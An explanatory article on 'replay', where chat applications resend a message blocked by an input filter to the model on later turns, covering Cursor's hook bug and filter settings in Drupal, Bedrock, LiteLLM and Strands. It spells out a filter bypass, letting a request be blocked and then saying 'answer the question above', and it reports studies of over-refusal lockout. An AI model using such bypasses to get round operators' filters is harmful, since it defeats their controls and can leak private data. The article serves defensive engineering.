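# How conversation history can return blocked content to a language model, and how to prevent it

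## What an input filter does, and how a chat application rebuilds its prompt

A chat application passes a person's messages to a large language model and shows that person the model's answers. Many applications also run an input filter, which uses rules or a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) to decide whether text may go to the model. A bank might use one to keep card numbers from an outside provider, and a homework site might use one to reject requests unrelated to school. Most chat applications send the earlier conversation with each new message, so if the application kept a blocked message, it can still reach the model on a later turn as part of the history. This is called replay. Whether it can occur depends on how the application builds each request and what the filter did with the message.

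### The message list

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In its developer guide, OpenAI calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to Claude models is also stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with each request. The model seems to the user to remember earlier messages because the application sends them again.

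Each request has a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a message list, which records user, assistant and tool messages in order. User messages contain what the person typed, assistant messages what the model answered, and tool messages what an outside program, such as a search engine, returned. The table below shows everything a public library's chat application would send over three turns, where a turn is one user message and its answer.

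| Position | Role | Text | Requests that carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the list | System prompt | Answer questions about the library's hours and loans. | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | User | When do you close on Friday? | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | Assistant | The library closes at 6 p.m. on Friday. | 2, 3 |
| 3 | User | And on Saturday? | 2, 3 |
| 4 | Assistant | It closes at 1 p.m. on Saturday. | 3 |
| 5 | User | Can I return a book after that? | 3 |

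The third request contains five messages, of which only the user's latest is new. Without tools, the list on turn *n* holds *n* user messages and *n* − 1 assistant messages, or 2*n* − 1 in all. On turn 20 the application sends 39 messages, 38 of them old. If the library's application also looked up loans in a database, the list would include the model's calls to that tool and the results. Text from web pages or documents can enter the list the same way.

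The model has no other record to compare the list with. Anthropic's documentation allows developers to write earlier assistant messages themselves, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives an example in which the developer writes the opening of a knock-knock joke, including the assistant's "Who's there?", and sends it as one request. So an application can drop, shorten or reword a message, and the model will work from whatever it receives. However, Anthropic asks developers to send the model's own messages back unchanged, and during tool use they must return the blocks containing its reasoning and tool calls exactly as they received them.

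Applications usually send the system prompt in its own field, but newer Claude models also accept a system instruction partway through the message list, with the same authority. A reviewer who wants to know what the model received therefore needs the whole request, as the application sent it.

### Where the history lives between turns

Some applications store the message list in the user's browser or phone app, which sends the whole list to the server with each new message. The user can then edit any part of it, including the assistant's messages. The server cannot detect these edits unless it signs the messages or keeps its own copy. The developer can also edit the list when it reaches the server, but cannot be sure that the device will keep the edited version.

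Applications beyond the prototype stage more often keep the history in a session store that the developer controls. The store may be a database, a file or a cache, and users can change it only through functions that the developer gives them. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library for building applications whose models use tools, includes such a store. OpenAI's *Sessions* shows one built on the small database SQLite, which keeps the history under a session name and supplies it to the next run. The developer never has to pass the history along by hand, and so may not know what is in it. The library also has functions for reading and changing the saved history, which OpenAI suggests using for "undo" and "clear chat" buttons. After an ordinary run, the library's JavaScript version saves the user's input and the model's output together. When the answer streams, arriving piece by piece as the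 model writes it, the library saves the input first and adds the output once the turn is complete.

The history can also stay with the provider. The application then sends only the new message and an identifier, and the provider looks up the rest. How long the provider keeps it differs a good deal:

- OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default. It also offers a lasting conversation object, whose contents have no 30-day limit.
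- Google stores each turn by default, for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier, according to Google's *Interactions API*.
- Anthropic has message threads in beta. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

Storing the history on the provider's servers does not give the model a memory. When a developer links one response to the next by its identifier, OpenAI's servers send the old messages to the model again, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input in the chain as input to the new request. Google's stored history does not include the system instruction or the list of tools, so the developer has to send both again on every turn.

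Editing a history that the provider holds takes a separate request, and the edits allowed depend on how the history is stored. OpenAI's *Delete an item* documents a command that removes a single entry from a conversation object, and Google lets developers delete a stored turn if they have its identifier. OpenAI's other method is a chain of linked responses, and a user in the developer forum thread *Responses API* wrote that older messages in it cannot be deleted. This is one developer's account, not documentation, so anyone who relies on such a chain should test it. OpenAI's *running agents* recommends the conversation object when several systems share one conversation, and each of those systems can then add to the history that the others send to the model.

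### What the filter does with the text

Vendors often call input filters "guardrails". Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses this name in its model-hosting service, Bedrock. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions a filter can take, and other products offer much the same options under other names.

Blocking a request means stopping it so that the model gives no answer. When Amazon Bedrock blocks a request, the application receives a message that the developer wrote in advance. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service discards the model's run and charges only for the check.

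Redacting a text means replacing part of it with a placeholder and letting the rest through. AWS calls this masking. "My name is Ana Ruiz and my card has expired" would become "My name is {NAME} and my card has expired", and the model would answer the altered sentence. AWS offers this action only for sensitive information such as names and email addresses. After redaction, two versions of the message exist, and the application may have either one when it saves the turn. The original version of a redacted text and the text of a blocked message are both rejected content.

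A filter can also record what it detects and let the text through unchanged. AWS recommends this for testing a setting before using it with real users. In AWS's sample record, a filter for violent content, set to its highest strength, detected something with low confidence and took no action. Had blocking been on, the filter would have blocked the text at that strength, so the developer learns that the setting may be too strict. The same record could mislead a reviewer, because it contains "detected: true" even though the text still went to the model.

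The filter itself can also break. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its separate Guardrails library, if a check cannot run, for instance because the developer misspelled the name of the model behind it, the library by default reports no violation and lets the request proceed. A filter that has never worked can therefore look like one that has found nothing wrong. A strict mode raises an error when a check cannot run.

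### Filters that run before the model, and filters that run beside it

Checking a message takes time, particularly when the filter is itself a model. An application can wait for the result before it calls the main model, or it can start both at once and discard the main model's answer if the filter blocks the message. Users see the same notice either way, but they may wait less when the two run together.

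The Agents SDK runs the input filter alongside the model by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have consumed tokens (the units of text providers use to measure and bill usage) or run tools by the time the filter flags the input. With the setting `runInParallel: false`, the check finishes before the model starts. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting for the check when starting the model would be too expensive or risky, and running the two together when speed matters more.

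A filter that finishes before the model starts can keep text from the model, which matters more than the difference in cost. When the filter runs at the same time as the model, the model receives the text regardless, and the filter can only stop the application from continuing with the answer. If the model has already used a tool to send an email or cancel an order, blocking the request does not undo that action. Redaction must also finish before the model starts, because replacing text with a placeholder doesn't help once the model has the original.

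The names of the stages are not much help in telling whether a filter runs before the model. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, the "preflight" stage runs before the model and the "input" stage runs in parallel with it. A check for private data in the "input" stage therefore cannot keep that data from reaching the model. AWS's description of Bedrock is less clear. AWS writes that the service discards the model's run when an input is blocked, which could mean that the run never starts or that it starts and its result is thrown away. AWS does not charge for the discarded run, but that does not show whether the run started.

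An input filter may also cover only part of the application. In the Agents SDK, where one agent (a model with its own instructions and tools) can hand work to another, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain. OpenAI advises developers who need a check around every tool call to attach one to each tool.

### Three events that look like a refusal

A user may see "Sorry, I can't help with that" because an input filter blocked the message, a classifier stopped the answer while the model was writing it, or the model itself declined. The application receives a different signal in each case, and different text may remain in the conversation history.

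When an input filter blocks a message, the user gets no answer from the model. OpenAI's libraries raise an error that the application has to catch. Anthropic's API returns error code 400 for input that fails its validation checks, including copyright checks, but the same code also covers formatting mistakes. The user's message can remain in the conversation history if the application saved it before the check, and the filter's notice may remain too. Bedrock returns the notice in place of an answer, so code that adds every answer to the message list will accidentally store the notice as an assistant message, as if the model had written it.

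A classifier that stops an answer midway leaves a fragment. In a sample from Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the model has produced only "Hello.." when the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal". The user's message and the fragment can then both end up in the history. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the fragment, and the company also requires them to reset the conversation's context before continuing. An application that monitors only its error rate will not detect the refusal because, as Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains, a stop reason belongs to a successful response, and a classifier's refusal arrives with the ordinary success code 200.

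These two events are not always clearly distinct. Anthropic's classifiers can also decline a request before the model has produced any output, and the response then contains no text. This leaves the application's history much as a block by an input filter would, with a user message and nothing after it.

Retrying a refused request on another model changes what remains in the conversation history. Anthropic offers a beta setting that does this automatically with a second Claude model. If the classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the second model continues from the partial text, and Anthropic tells developers to keep that text in the message list for the next turn. If the answer was not streaming, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts over. In both cases, the user's message that triggered the classifier stays in the list, followed by a complete answer, unless the developer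 removes it.

When the model itself declines, the application receives the refusal as an ordinary answer. The user's message and the whole refusal normally go into the history, and the model receives both again on the next turn. Neither is rejected content, since no filter blocked or redacted anything. No separate field marks the answer as a refusal, so counting refusals requires examining the wording of answers. The application should also record the cause of each stop when it happens, because a log that holds only the on-screen apology will not show what caused it.

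## How a blocked message reaches the model on a later turn

A blocked message can still reach the model even if the filter finishes before the model starts and makes the right decision about every message it reads. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, have reported a bug of this kind that takes two messages to reproduce.

### The Cursor bug, turn by turn

Cursor lets developers add hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points in the agent's work. Cursor's *Hooks* lists scanning for personal data and secrets among the uses of hooks. One hook, `beforeSubmitPrompt`, runs after the user presses send and before Cursor contacts its servers. The script receives the new prompt and any attachments, and returns `continue: true` to allow the prompt or `continue: false` to block it.

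A developer described the bug on Cursor's forum under the title *Blocked messages (BeforeSubmitPrompt hook returns continue: false) are still included in later LLM context/history*. Their hook blocked any prompt containing the word "basketball". The post includes the steps but not the requests, so the table below reconstructs the message list from the post's description, without the system prompt.

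| Step | Hook's decision | Message list in Cursor's history | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks "Who's the best basketball player in the history?" | Block | The basketball question | Nothing |
| The user writes "answer the question above" | Allow | The basketball question, then "answer the question above" | Both messages |
| The model answers | None (the hook reads only prompts) | Both user messages and the answer | Nothing further |

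The hook worked correctly both times. The second message doesn't contain the forbidden word, and the model can interpret it only because Cursor sent the blocked question along with it. If the user then asked about something else, the next request would contain four messages, with the basketball question still first.

A member of Cursor's staff replied that this was a known bug and that a blocked message should not stay in the conversation. The suggested workaround was to start a new chat after each block, which clears the history. The developer objected that this also throws away everything the agent has learned about the task. They wanted the agent to find out why the hook had blocked the request and try a permitted one instead. They also asked when a fix would arrive, but the thread gives no date.

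Even without the bug, the `beforeSubmitPrompt` hook could not do what the developer wanted. It can return a notice for the user, but it cannot send the agent a message or alter the prompt. A script that finds a phone number in the prompt therefore has to block the whole message instead of redacting the number, and the whole message then stays in the history. Cursor's hook that runs before a tool can both send the agent a message and alter the input.

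A later post, *beforeSubmitPrompt hook block is broken*, concerns version 3.0.12 of Cursor, built on 4 April 2026. This time, any new message in the same chat carried the blocked message along, even if the user did not mention it. The staff member who replied had seen from a screenshot that the hook was detecting personal data. They again called the problem a known bug and described a new chat as "the only reliable option right now."

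There appears to be no public notice of a fix as of October 2026. An early September copy of Cursor's hook documentation doesn't explain what happens to a prompt after it is blocked. According to the documentation, a script receives the path to a transcript of the conversation if transcripts are switched on, so it could in principle search the transcript for old messages. But the documentation doesn't specify whether the transcript includes blocked prompts, and a script that found one could only block the new prompt, because it can't delete the old one. Anyone who relies on this hook should try the two messages on their own version.

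### Three conditions for a replay

Replay occurs when three conditions hold together:

1. The application or the provider saves the rejected content in the history.
2. One of them sends that content to the model again on a later turn.
3. No filter checks the content again before the model receives it.

Cursor met all three conditions. It saved the blocked message, resent it on later turns, and didn't check the whole history. Its workaround is to start a new chat, which has no earlier messages to resend. Stripping the blocked message from the history keeps it from being saved, and checking the whole history catches it if it was saved.

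A developer may not notice that the application saved a message before the filter blocked it, because the blocked turn produces no answer. The resending can also be hard to see. If the provider holds the history, the application's outgoing requests contain only the newest message, so inspecting them won't show that earlier messages are also sent to the model.

How many times the model receives a blocked message depends on how much history the application sends. If the application sends the full history and the filter blocks a message on turn 2 of a 20-turn conversation, the model receives that message on each of the 18 later turns. An application that sends only the last ten messages will eventually drop the blocked message, but the model's answers may have repeated parts of it by then.

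The gap between what the filter checks and what the operator wants can be written down exactly. On turn *t*, the model receives

$$C_t = (s, h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}, m_t)$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $h_i$ is whatever turn $i$ left in the history, and $m_t$ is the newest user message. Let $F$ be the filter, which returns either "allow" or "block" for any text. A newest-message check establishes only that

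$$F(m_t) = \text{allow}.$$

The operator wants

$$F(x) = \text{allow} \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ in } C_t.$$

In the Cursor example, $C_2 = (s, h_1, m_2)$. The newest message, $m_2$, is "answer the question above", and $F(m_2)$ is "allow". But $h_1$ contains the basketball question, for which $F$ had already returned "block".

Checking only the newest message is enough as long as blocked messages stay out of the history, nothing else enters the history without a check, and the filter's rules stay the same. On turn 1 there is no history, so the filter checks everything the user has sent. If the application saves that message only when the filter allows it, the history on turn 2 contains only allowed user text, so the filter needs to check only the new message. By induction, the same is true of every later turn.

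The argument fails at its first step in Cursor's bug, because the application keeps $m_1$ after the filter has blocked it. The other assumptions can also fail. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on remote machines, sometimes begin in a read-only environment, and Cursor states that hooks do not run during those early turns, so anything the user writes then can enter the history unchecked. Users can also edit a history stored in their own browser. If an operator adds a rule partway through a conversation, the earlier messages were never checked against it.

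### How products come to check only the newest message

Most of these filters could read the whole message list. Developers limit them to the newest message because this is faster and cheaper, and an old message can otherwise trigger the filter repeatedly. This limit is the default in some products, while in others the developer has to choose it.

| Product | What limits the check to the newest message | Does it apply by default? |
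|---|---|---|
| Drupal, `RegexpGuardrail` and `RestrictToTopic` | The plugins' own code | Yes, as reported in the issue |
| Drupal, moderation guardrail | `scan_all_user_messages` set to FALSE | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock, Converse API | `guardContent` placed around the newest message only | No |
| LiteLLM, Bedrock filters | `experimental_use_latest_role_message_only` set to true | No |
| Strands Agents, Python | `guardrail_latest_message` set to True | No |
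| Strands Agents, TypeScript | `guardLatestUserMessage` set to true | No |

The AI module for Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, includes several input filters. As abhisekmazumdar reported in *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, two of them receive the full chat history but discard all but the last message. One compares text with a pattern, and the other keeps a conversation on a chosen topic. In the issue's example, a user sends something the filter would normally catch, then something harmless. The filter checks only the harmless message and lets the request through.

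abhisekmazumdar proposed either a new plugin or a "Scan all user messages" option on the existing ones, and left the choice between them open. The issue shows no resolution.

A third Drupal filter already has an option with that name. The filter sends user messages to a model provider's moderation classifier and stops the request if the classifier flags one. According to Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail*, the option is off by default, so the filter sends only the latest user message, but the sample configuration on the same page turns it on. Even with the option on, the filter doesn't check text from tools or earlier answers.

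Amazon Bedrock's filter checks all the text in the message list unless the developer marks part of it with a field called `guardContent`. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* warns that once the field appears anywhere in the messages, the filter skips everything outside it. A developer who adds the field to emphasize one message therefore also turns off the check on all the others. AWS presents this as a useful way to check only the most recent message. In its example, a user asks for a playlist of pop songs and then for one of heavy metal, and only the heavy metal request is marked.

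With tracing turned on, Bedrock reports how much text it checked. In AWS's sample response for a blocked request, the filter checked 39 of 72 characters. The 39 are the sentence "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs." The other 33 match the length of an unmarked instruction in the same message, "Only answer with a list of songs." In a real conversation, the unchecked part would grow with every turn. In the playlist conversation, which has only three messages, the marked request is 41 of about 224 characters, assuming that Bedrock includes the assistant's text in the total.

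A reviewer can check this count for a gap between the two numbers, which means that the model may have received text the filter did not read, though the count doesn't show which text. AWS adds that some kinds of filter still read unmarked text. In its example, a filter for the word "background" catches the word outside the marked part. That is hard to reconcile with the warning that the filter skips all unmarked content, so a developer should test each kind of filter separately. When a developer uses the filter through the Converse API, it doesn't evaluate tool results, whether or not messages are marked.

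LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an application's requests to different model providers and can send text to Bedrock's filter along the way. By default, it sends the filter the entire message history, according to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*. With `experimental_use_latest_role_message_only` turned on, it sends only the most recent user message, so the filter doesn't check attachments in earlier messages either. LiteLLM still labels the option experimental and says it will use feedback to decide whether to make it the default. It recommends the option for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and other clients that put system instructions in the message list, where the filter might block them by mistake. That is a sensible reason to skip system instructions, but the option also skips the user's earlier messages.

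LiteLLM has another option, `only_scan_new_messages`, that saves much of the same work without this problem. The gateway stores a fingerprint (a SHA-256 hash) of each piece of text that has passed the filter in that conversation. On the next turn, it skips any text whose fingerprint it has stored and sends the rest to the filter. A blocked message has no stored fingerprint, so the gateway sends it to the filter again if it comes back. It also rechecks an old message that someone has edited. This follows the induction argument properly, because the gateway skips only text that the filter has already allowed. LiteLLM still advises scanning the full input when a rule depends on several messages read together. For example, a filter that receives only "answer the question above" has no access to the question.

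Strands Agents, a software library for building agents, can also use Bedrock's filter. Its option for checking only the latest message is available in both the Python and TypeScript versions, under the names in the table, and is off by default in both. Strands Agents' *strands.models.bedrock*, a published copy of the Python source code, shows that when the option is on, the library puts Bedrock's `guardContent` field around the newest user message and sends the rest of the list unmarked, so the model still receives the whole list.

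Strands Agents recommends the option for long conversations in which earlier messages "have already been validated." That description could also cover a message that the filter checked and blocked. If the application kept that message in the conversation history, it can reach the model on a later turn.

When Bedrock's filter blocks an input, Strands overwrites the user's message in the history by default, as Strands Agents' guide to guardrails explains. A developer can then have the filter check only the newest message without sending the blocked one to the model again. But a developer can also turn off the overwriting, which has its own setting, `guardrail_redact_input`. If it is off and the filter checks only the newest message, the blocked message stays in the history and the filter doesn't check it again.

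Tool use can leave a request with no marked text, because the published Python code marks a message only if it is the last in the list. After a tool has run, the last entry is the tool's result, which the code does not mark. Under AWS's rule, Bedrock would then go back to checking the whole conversation. An old rejected message could therefore go unchecked when the user sends a follow-up, then cause a block when the agent uses a tool. The TypeScript version of Strands Agents avoids this by searching back for the last user message that contains text or an image.

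### Why replay undermines the filter

People who want to get past a filter usually have to disguise their request. With replay, they can write it in plain words, let the filter block it, and then refer to it in a later message. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the original one already flagged the request. The user doesn't need to know how the filter works either. Someone might type "Answer the question above" after an error message simply because they thought the first attempt had failed.

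The replay does not appear in the filter's log. For the basketball conversation, the log would contain a block followed by an allow, both correct. An operator who counted blocked messages, or had a colleague check a sample of the filter's decisions, would conclude that the filter was working. To find the replay, they would have to compare the log with the full request the model received on the next turn. Few filters record anything like Bedrock's character count, which at least shows that some text was not checked.

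Private data can leak without anyone trying to get past the filter. Suppose a bank's customer pastes a card number into the chat, and the filter blocks the message because an outside company runs the model. The customer then asks for the opening hours. If the application has kept the blocked message in the conversation history, it sends the card number to that company along with the question. The customer would reasonably believe that the number was never sent, because the application said it had blocked the message. The later Cursor post describes the same sequence with personal data.

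The effect on the filter's overall protection can be large. Imagine that 100 customers each paste a card number, and the filter catches 98 of them. Two numbers reach the provider immediately. If half of the 98 blocked customers then send another message in the same chat, another 49 numbers reach the provider, for a total of 51. In general, if the filter catches a share *p* of such messages and a share *q* of the blocked users continue the conversation, the share that eventually reaches the model is

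$$(1 - p) + pq.$$

When *p* is close to 1, the result depends almost entirely on *q*, which measures how often people keep talking. In this example, raising the accuracy of the bank's filter from 98 to 99 percent would make almost no difference.

### What may still stop the answer

The model may decline to answer a replayed message, particularly if its developer trained it to refuse that kind of request. It may also ignore the old message when the new one is about something else. The Cursor posts describe individual conversations, so they don't show how often a model acts on a replayed message.

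Whether the model declines depends largely on what the filter is for. A model has no built-in reason to refuse a question about basketball, since the ban existed only in the developer's hook. The same is true of many business rules, such as a homework site's ban on questions unrelated to school. The operator could repeat the rule in the system prompt, and the model might then follow it, but the operator presumably added a filter to avoid relying on that.

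An output filter, which checks the model's answer before the user sees it, can also catch the problem. Some applications don't have one, and the Drupal moderation filter lets every output pass. Other filters may not recognize the answer without the question. For example, a rule that looks for the word "basketball" would allow a reply consisting of a player's name. A classifier has a better chance if the developer gives it the conversation as context.

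An output filter or a refusal by the model comes too late to protect the bank's customer, because the provider already has the card number by then. The provider may store it for as long as it stores the rest of the conversation.

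## Checking the whole history and blocking the replay

The most direct way to stop a replay is to have the filter check everything the model is about to receive. On each turn, the application passes the full message list to the filter and sends the request only if the filter allows every message. In the Cursor conversation, the second request would contain both the basketball question and "answer the question above", so the filter would find the forbidden word and block the request.

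But the basketball question is still in the history. If the user next asks for help with a sorting function, the third request also contains the basketball question, so the filter blocks it too. The user is now in lockout, which means every later turn fails, however harmless, until someone removes the old message or starts a new chat. Whether a whole-history check suits an application depends mostly on how much damage lockout would do.

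### What the check can catch

Checking just the newest message is safe only if the earlier messages contain no blocked content. Checking the whole history works no matter how a message got into it, because the filter checks every text in the request on every turn.

This is a strong reason to use it where the developer can't vouch for the history. For example, several systems may write to one conversation object, and some may not run the filter.

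An application can block a replay even when nobody can edit the history. One developer reported that old messages in OpenAI's chains of linked responses can't be deleted, but an application can still refuse to continue such a chain. The filter needs access to the old messages, so an application that sends only the newest message and an identifier has to fetch the stored messages and check them itself, or rely on a filter that the provider runs on the assembled request. If it fetches them, another system could add a message in the short time between the fetch and the request.

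A whole-history check can also catch a request that the user has split across several messages, which stripping can't do if each message passes on its own. Suppose the bank's customer presses send too early and so sends a card number in two halves. A rule that looks for sixteen digits allows both messages because each contains only eight. If the filter joins the user's messages before applying the rule, it finds the whole number on the second turn and blocks the request. The provider already has the first eight digits but doesn't get the rest.

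For this to work, the filter has to read the messages together, and some whole-history checks don't. Drupal's "Scan all user messages" option sends each message to the moderation classifier separately, so it would miss a card number split across two messages. One of the two fixes that abhisekmazumdar proposed for Drupal's other filters has the same limit. Even a pattern search over the complete list of messages can miss the number, because the assistant's reply sits between the two halves.

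Filters also differ in which parts of the history they check. Besides tool results, Amazon Bedrock skips the system prompt unless the developer marks it for checking, as AWS notes. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers review everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and text from connected services.

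### Lockout in practice

Granite Guardian, an IBM model that developers can use as an input filter, judges each prompt together with the complete chat history. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* warns customers about lockout: once a conversation includes a message the filter has flagged as a risk, "all subsequent messages fail the safety check." The feature is still in beta.

Customers of v0, Vercel's tool for building web applications by chat, have run into the same problem. In the forum thread *I paid for credits yesterday*, one complained that v0 kept stopping every task with a notice about content filter restrictions. A reply explained that v0 sends recent chat history with each prompt, so anything in the chat that triggers the filter will trigger it again on later messages. The customer had apparently been looking for the problem in their new requests, but an earlier request had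 caused it.

Anthropic notes that content the user didn't type can trigger its checks, since the checks also read files and search results. Gavranović (2025), in *Azure OpenAI API*, described a scheduling assistant whose user asked for a daily report, then disabled it, then asked to have it on the tenth of each month. Azure's filter blocked the last request as a suspected attempt to get around the rules. A Microsoft moderator replied that tool traces or other earlier content could cause the filter to flag the whole sequence, and suggested logging the full request to find the cause. Nobody in the thread confirmed that earlier content had caused the block.

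How much a lockout matters depends on what the user would lose by starting again. BastionGPT, a chat assistant for clinicians, tells users in *Why is my sensitive content blocked?* to always open a new chat after a filter triggers, and Cursor's staff gave similar advice. A bank customer who has asked two questions about opening hours would lose little by doing this. The v0 user in the thread *Urgent*, whose blocked chat had grown to almost two million tokens, would lose much more, because a new chat would keep all the code but not the discussion behind it.

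An application can help a locked-out user by telling them which message caused the block. AWS offers an interface that checks a list of messages and returns scores without blocking anything. According to AWS's *Concepts*, the results for private data also give the position of the message and of the text within it. The bank's application could then show "Your second message contains a card number. Remove it to continue." For violence or insults, the result is only a severity score, so the application may have to submit the messages one at a time to find the cause.

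### Resetting the conversation, or retrying on another model

Anthropic warns that refusals will continue if a developer doesn't reset the conversation after one of its classifiers refuses a request. The developer can rephrase or remove the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the history. Retrying on a second Claude model, by contrast, leaves the refused text in the history.

| Response to a refusal | Is the refused text still in the history? | What the user loses |
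|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the turn | No, unless the new wording repeats it | The original wording |
| Remove the turn | No | That request |
| Clear the history | No | The whole conversation |
| Retry on another model | Yes | Access to the first model, usually for the rest of the conversation |

When Anthropic's sample code detects a refusal, it replaces the message list with an empty one. This is easy to write and clearly leaves none of the earlier conversation in the history. But a developer who copies the code into a product for long conversations will delete a lot of harmless text after every refusal, even a mistaken one.

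The warning describes continued refusals as certain, but Anthropic's help page for users of its Claude apps says only that returning to the original model "may" trigger the safeguards again if the original request is still in the conversation. Developers should therefore expect continued refusals but not rely on them. If the model must never receive the old text, the application has to remove it.

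A retry, as Anthropic describes it, intentionally sends the refused request to a different Claude model, which applies its own safeguards and may also refuse. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the permitted second models for Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 include Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a request that is too risky for a very capable model may be acceptable for a weaker one. If a request asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead of retrying.

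This reasoning doesn't apply to most operators' filters. A bank's customer is no better off if a less capable model receives the card number, and a homework site has no reason to send banned questions to a cheaper model. Anthropic's automatic retry won't override these filters, because only a refusal by Anthropic's own safety classifiers triggers it. A developer's own retry code could override one by mistake if it handled every kind of block the same way.

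After a successful retry, the conversation is still locked out of the first model. Anthropic's API therefore records which model answered and sends later requests straight to it for about an hour, if those requests also have the retry setting on. Without that record, the first model's classifier would probably decline every new turn before the second model answered it. The Claude apps likewise keep the conversation on the less capable model until the user switches back. Users still get answers, which is clearly better than an ordinary lockout, but one flagged request can lower the quality of all later answers.

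An application that neither resets nor retries may also pay for the failed turns. Anthropic bills for refusals that concern biological harm, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, even when the model has produced no output. In a conversation locked out for one of these reasons, the customer would pay for the whole history as input on each new attempt. Other refusals are free if the model has produced no output, but they still count against the customer's rate limits.

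### The "Violation State" study

Most evidence of lockout comes from documentation and complaints. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) instead reports an experiment that DeVilling ran by hand in ChatGPT's web interface on 14 November 2025. The interface displayed the model name as GPT-5.1.

DeVilling opened 30 conversations by uploading a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asking ChatGPT to remove the white text. After ChatGPT refused, DeVilling asked for a clean recreation of the room that didn't copy the image, and ChatGPT refused again. DeVilling then made four harmless image requests, always in the same order: a modern kitchen, a cozy bedroom, an abstract pattern in blue and gold, and a coffee cup on a table. Each conversation ended with a request for a short Python program to calculate mortgage payments. Ten control conversations had no photograph and began with the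 kitchen request.

| Request | Refused after the watermark request | Refused in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Modern kitchen | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Cozy bedroom | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Abstract pattern | 28 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Coffee cup | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| All images | 116 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| Python program | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

The difference is too large to be chance. DeVilling's statistical test counts every image request separately, although four requests in one conversation are not really independent. Counting conversations instead gives much the same result. The four successes came from four different conversations, so ChatGPT refused at least three of the four images in each of the 30 test conversations. It refused none in the control conversations. The lockout was partial, since ChatGPT wrote the Python program every time.

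The cause of the refusals is much less clear. DeVilling suggests two explanations but tests neither. ChatGPT may have set a flag on the conversation after the first refusal, or it may have passed the whole conversation, including the photograph, to a filter that misjudged the kitchen and the coffee cup. Only the second would be a whole-history check. Deleting the watermark request would help in the second case but might not remove a flag. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT's answers attributed the refusals to the earlier requests. That fits both explanations, and a model's account of why a filter stopped it may be only a plausible guess.

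The experiment also can't separate the effect of the refused request from that of the uploaded photograph, because the controls contained neither. A third group with the same photograph and a harmless question about it would have helped.

DeVilling also reports that the effect did not fade over roughly ten minutes, but the timing figures are questionable. The refusals in the three time periods add up to 117, not 116. The periods also cover all 120 image requests, even though DeVilling did not systematically record times for the first 20 conversations.

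One person ran the whole study and classified the answers, using a single interface and apparently in a single day. The study is good evidence that a refusal could disable image requests for the rest of a ChatGPT conversation in November 2025, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens elsewhere or whether ChatGPT still does this.

### Tokens and false alarms

Even without a lockout, a whole-history check costs more because the filter reads old messages again on every turn. Consider a conversation of 20 turns in which each user message is 200 tokens long, and a filter that reads only user messages. A newest-message check reads 20 × 200 = 4,000 tokens in total. A whole-history check reads one message on the first turn, two on the second, and so on:

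$$200 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 200 \times \frac{20 \times 21}{2} = 42{,}000.$$

That is ten and a half times as much, and the ratio grows as the conversation gets longer. If the filter also reads the assistant's answers, also 200 tokens each, the total rises to 80,000 tokens. A filter that checks one message per call, as Drupal's does, needs 210 calls for the same 20 turns instead of 20. According to Drupal, OpenAI's moderation service is free to call, so the extra calls would mainly add waiting time.

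The main model and the filter both read the whole history on every turn, so the amount of text each one reads grows at about the same rate. If the filter costs a tenth as much per token, it adds about a tenth to the cost of input, however long the conversation gets. The filter adds a larger share if the provider discounts text the main model has read before but doesn't discount the filter's rereading.

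False alarms are the more serious problem. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, its errors are independent of each other, and it always returns the same verdict on the same message. Suppose also that flagged messages stay in the history and the user completes all 20 turns. With a newest-message check, the expected number of blocked turns is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. With a whole-history check, turn *t* goes through only if the filter has correctly allowed all *t* messages, which has a probability of $0.99^t$. The expected number of blocked turns is therefore

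$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 1.97.$$

The next table extends both calculations to other lengths.

| Turns | Tokens read, newest message | Tokens read, whole history | Blocked turns, newest message | Blocked turns, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 42,000 | 0.2 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 255,000 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 | 1 | 37.2 |

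Under these assumptions, the filter wrongly flags at least one message in about 18 percent of 20-turn conversations, and the same conversations are affected under either setting. With a newest-message check, the user loses the flagged turn, rephrases, and carries on. With a whole-history check, the user loses that turn and every turn after it, on average almost 11 turns per affected conversation. An operator who looks only at the share of conversations with a false alarm would not notice this difference.

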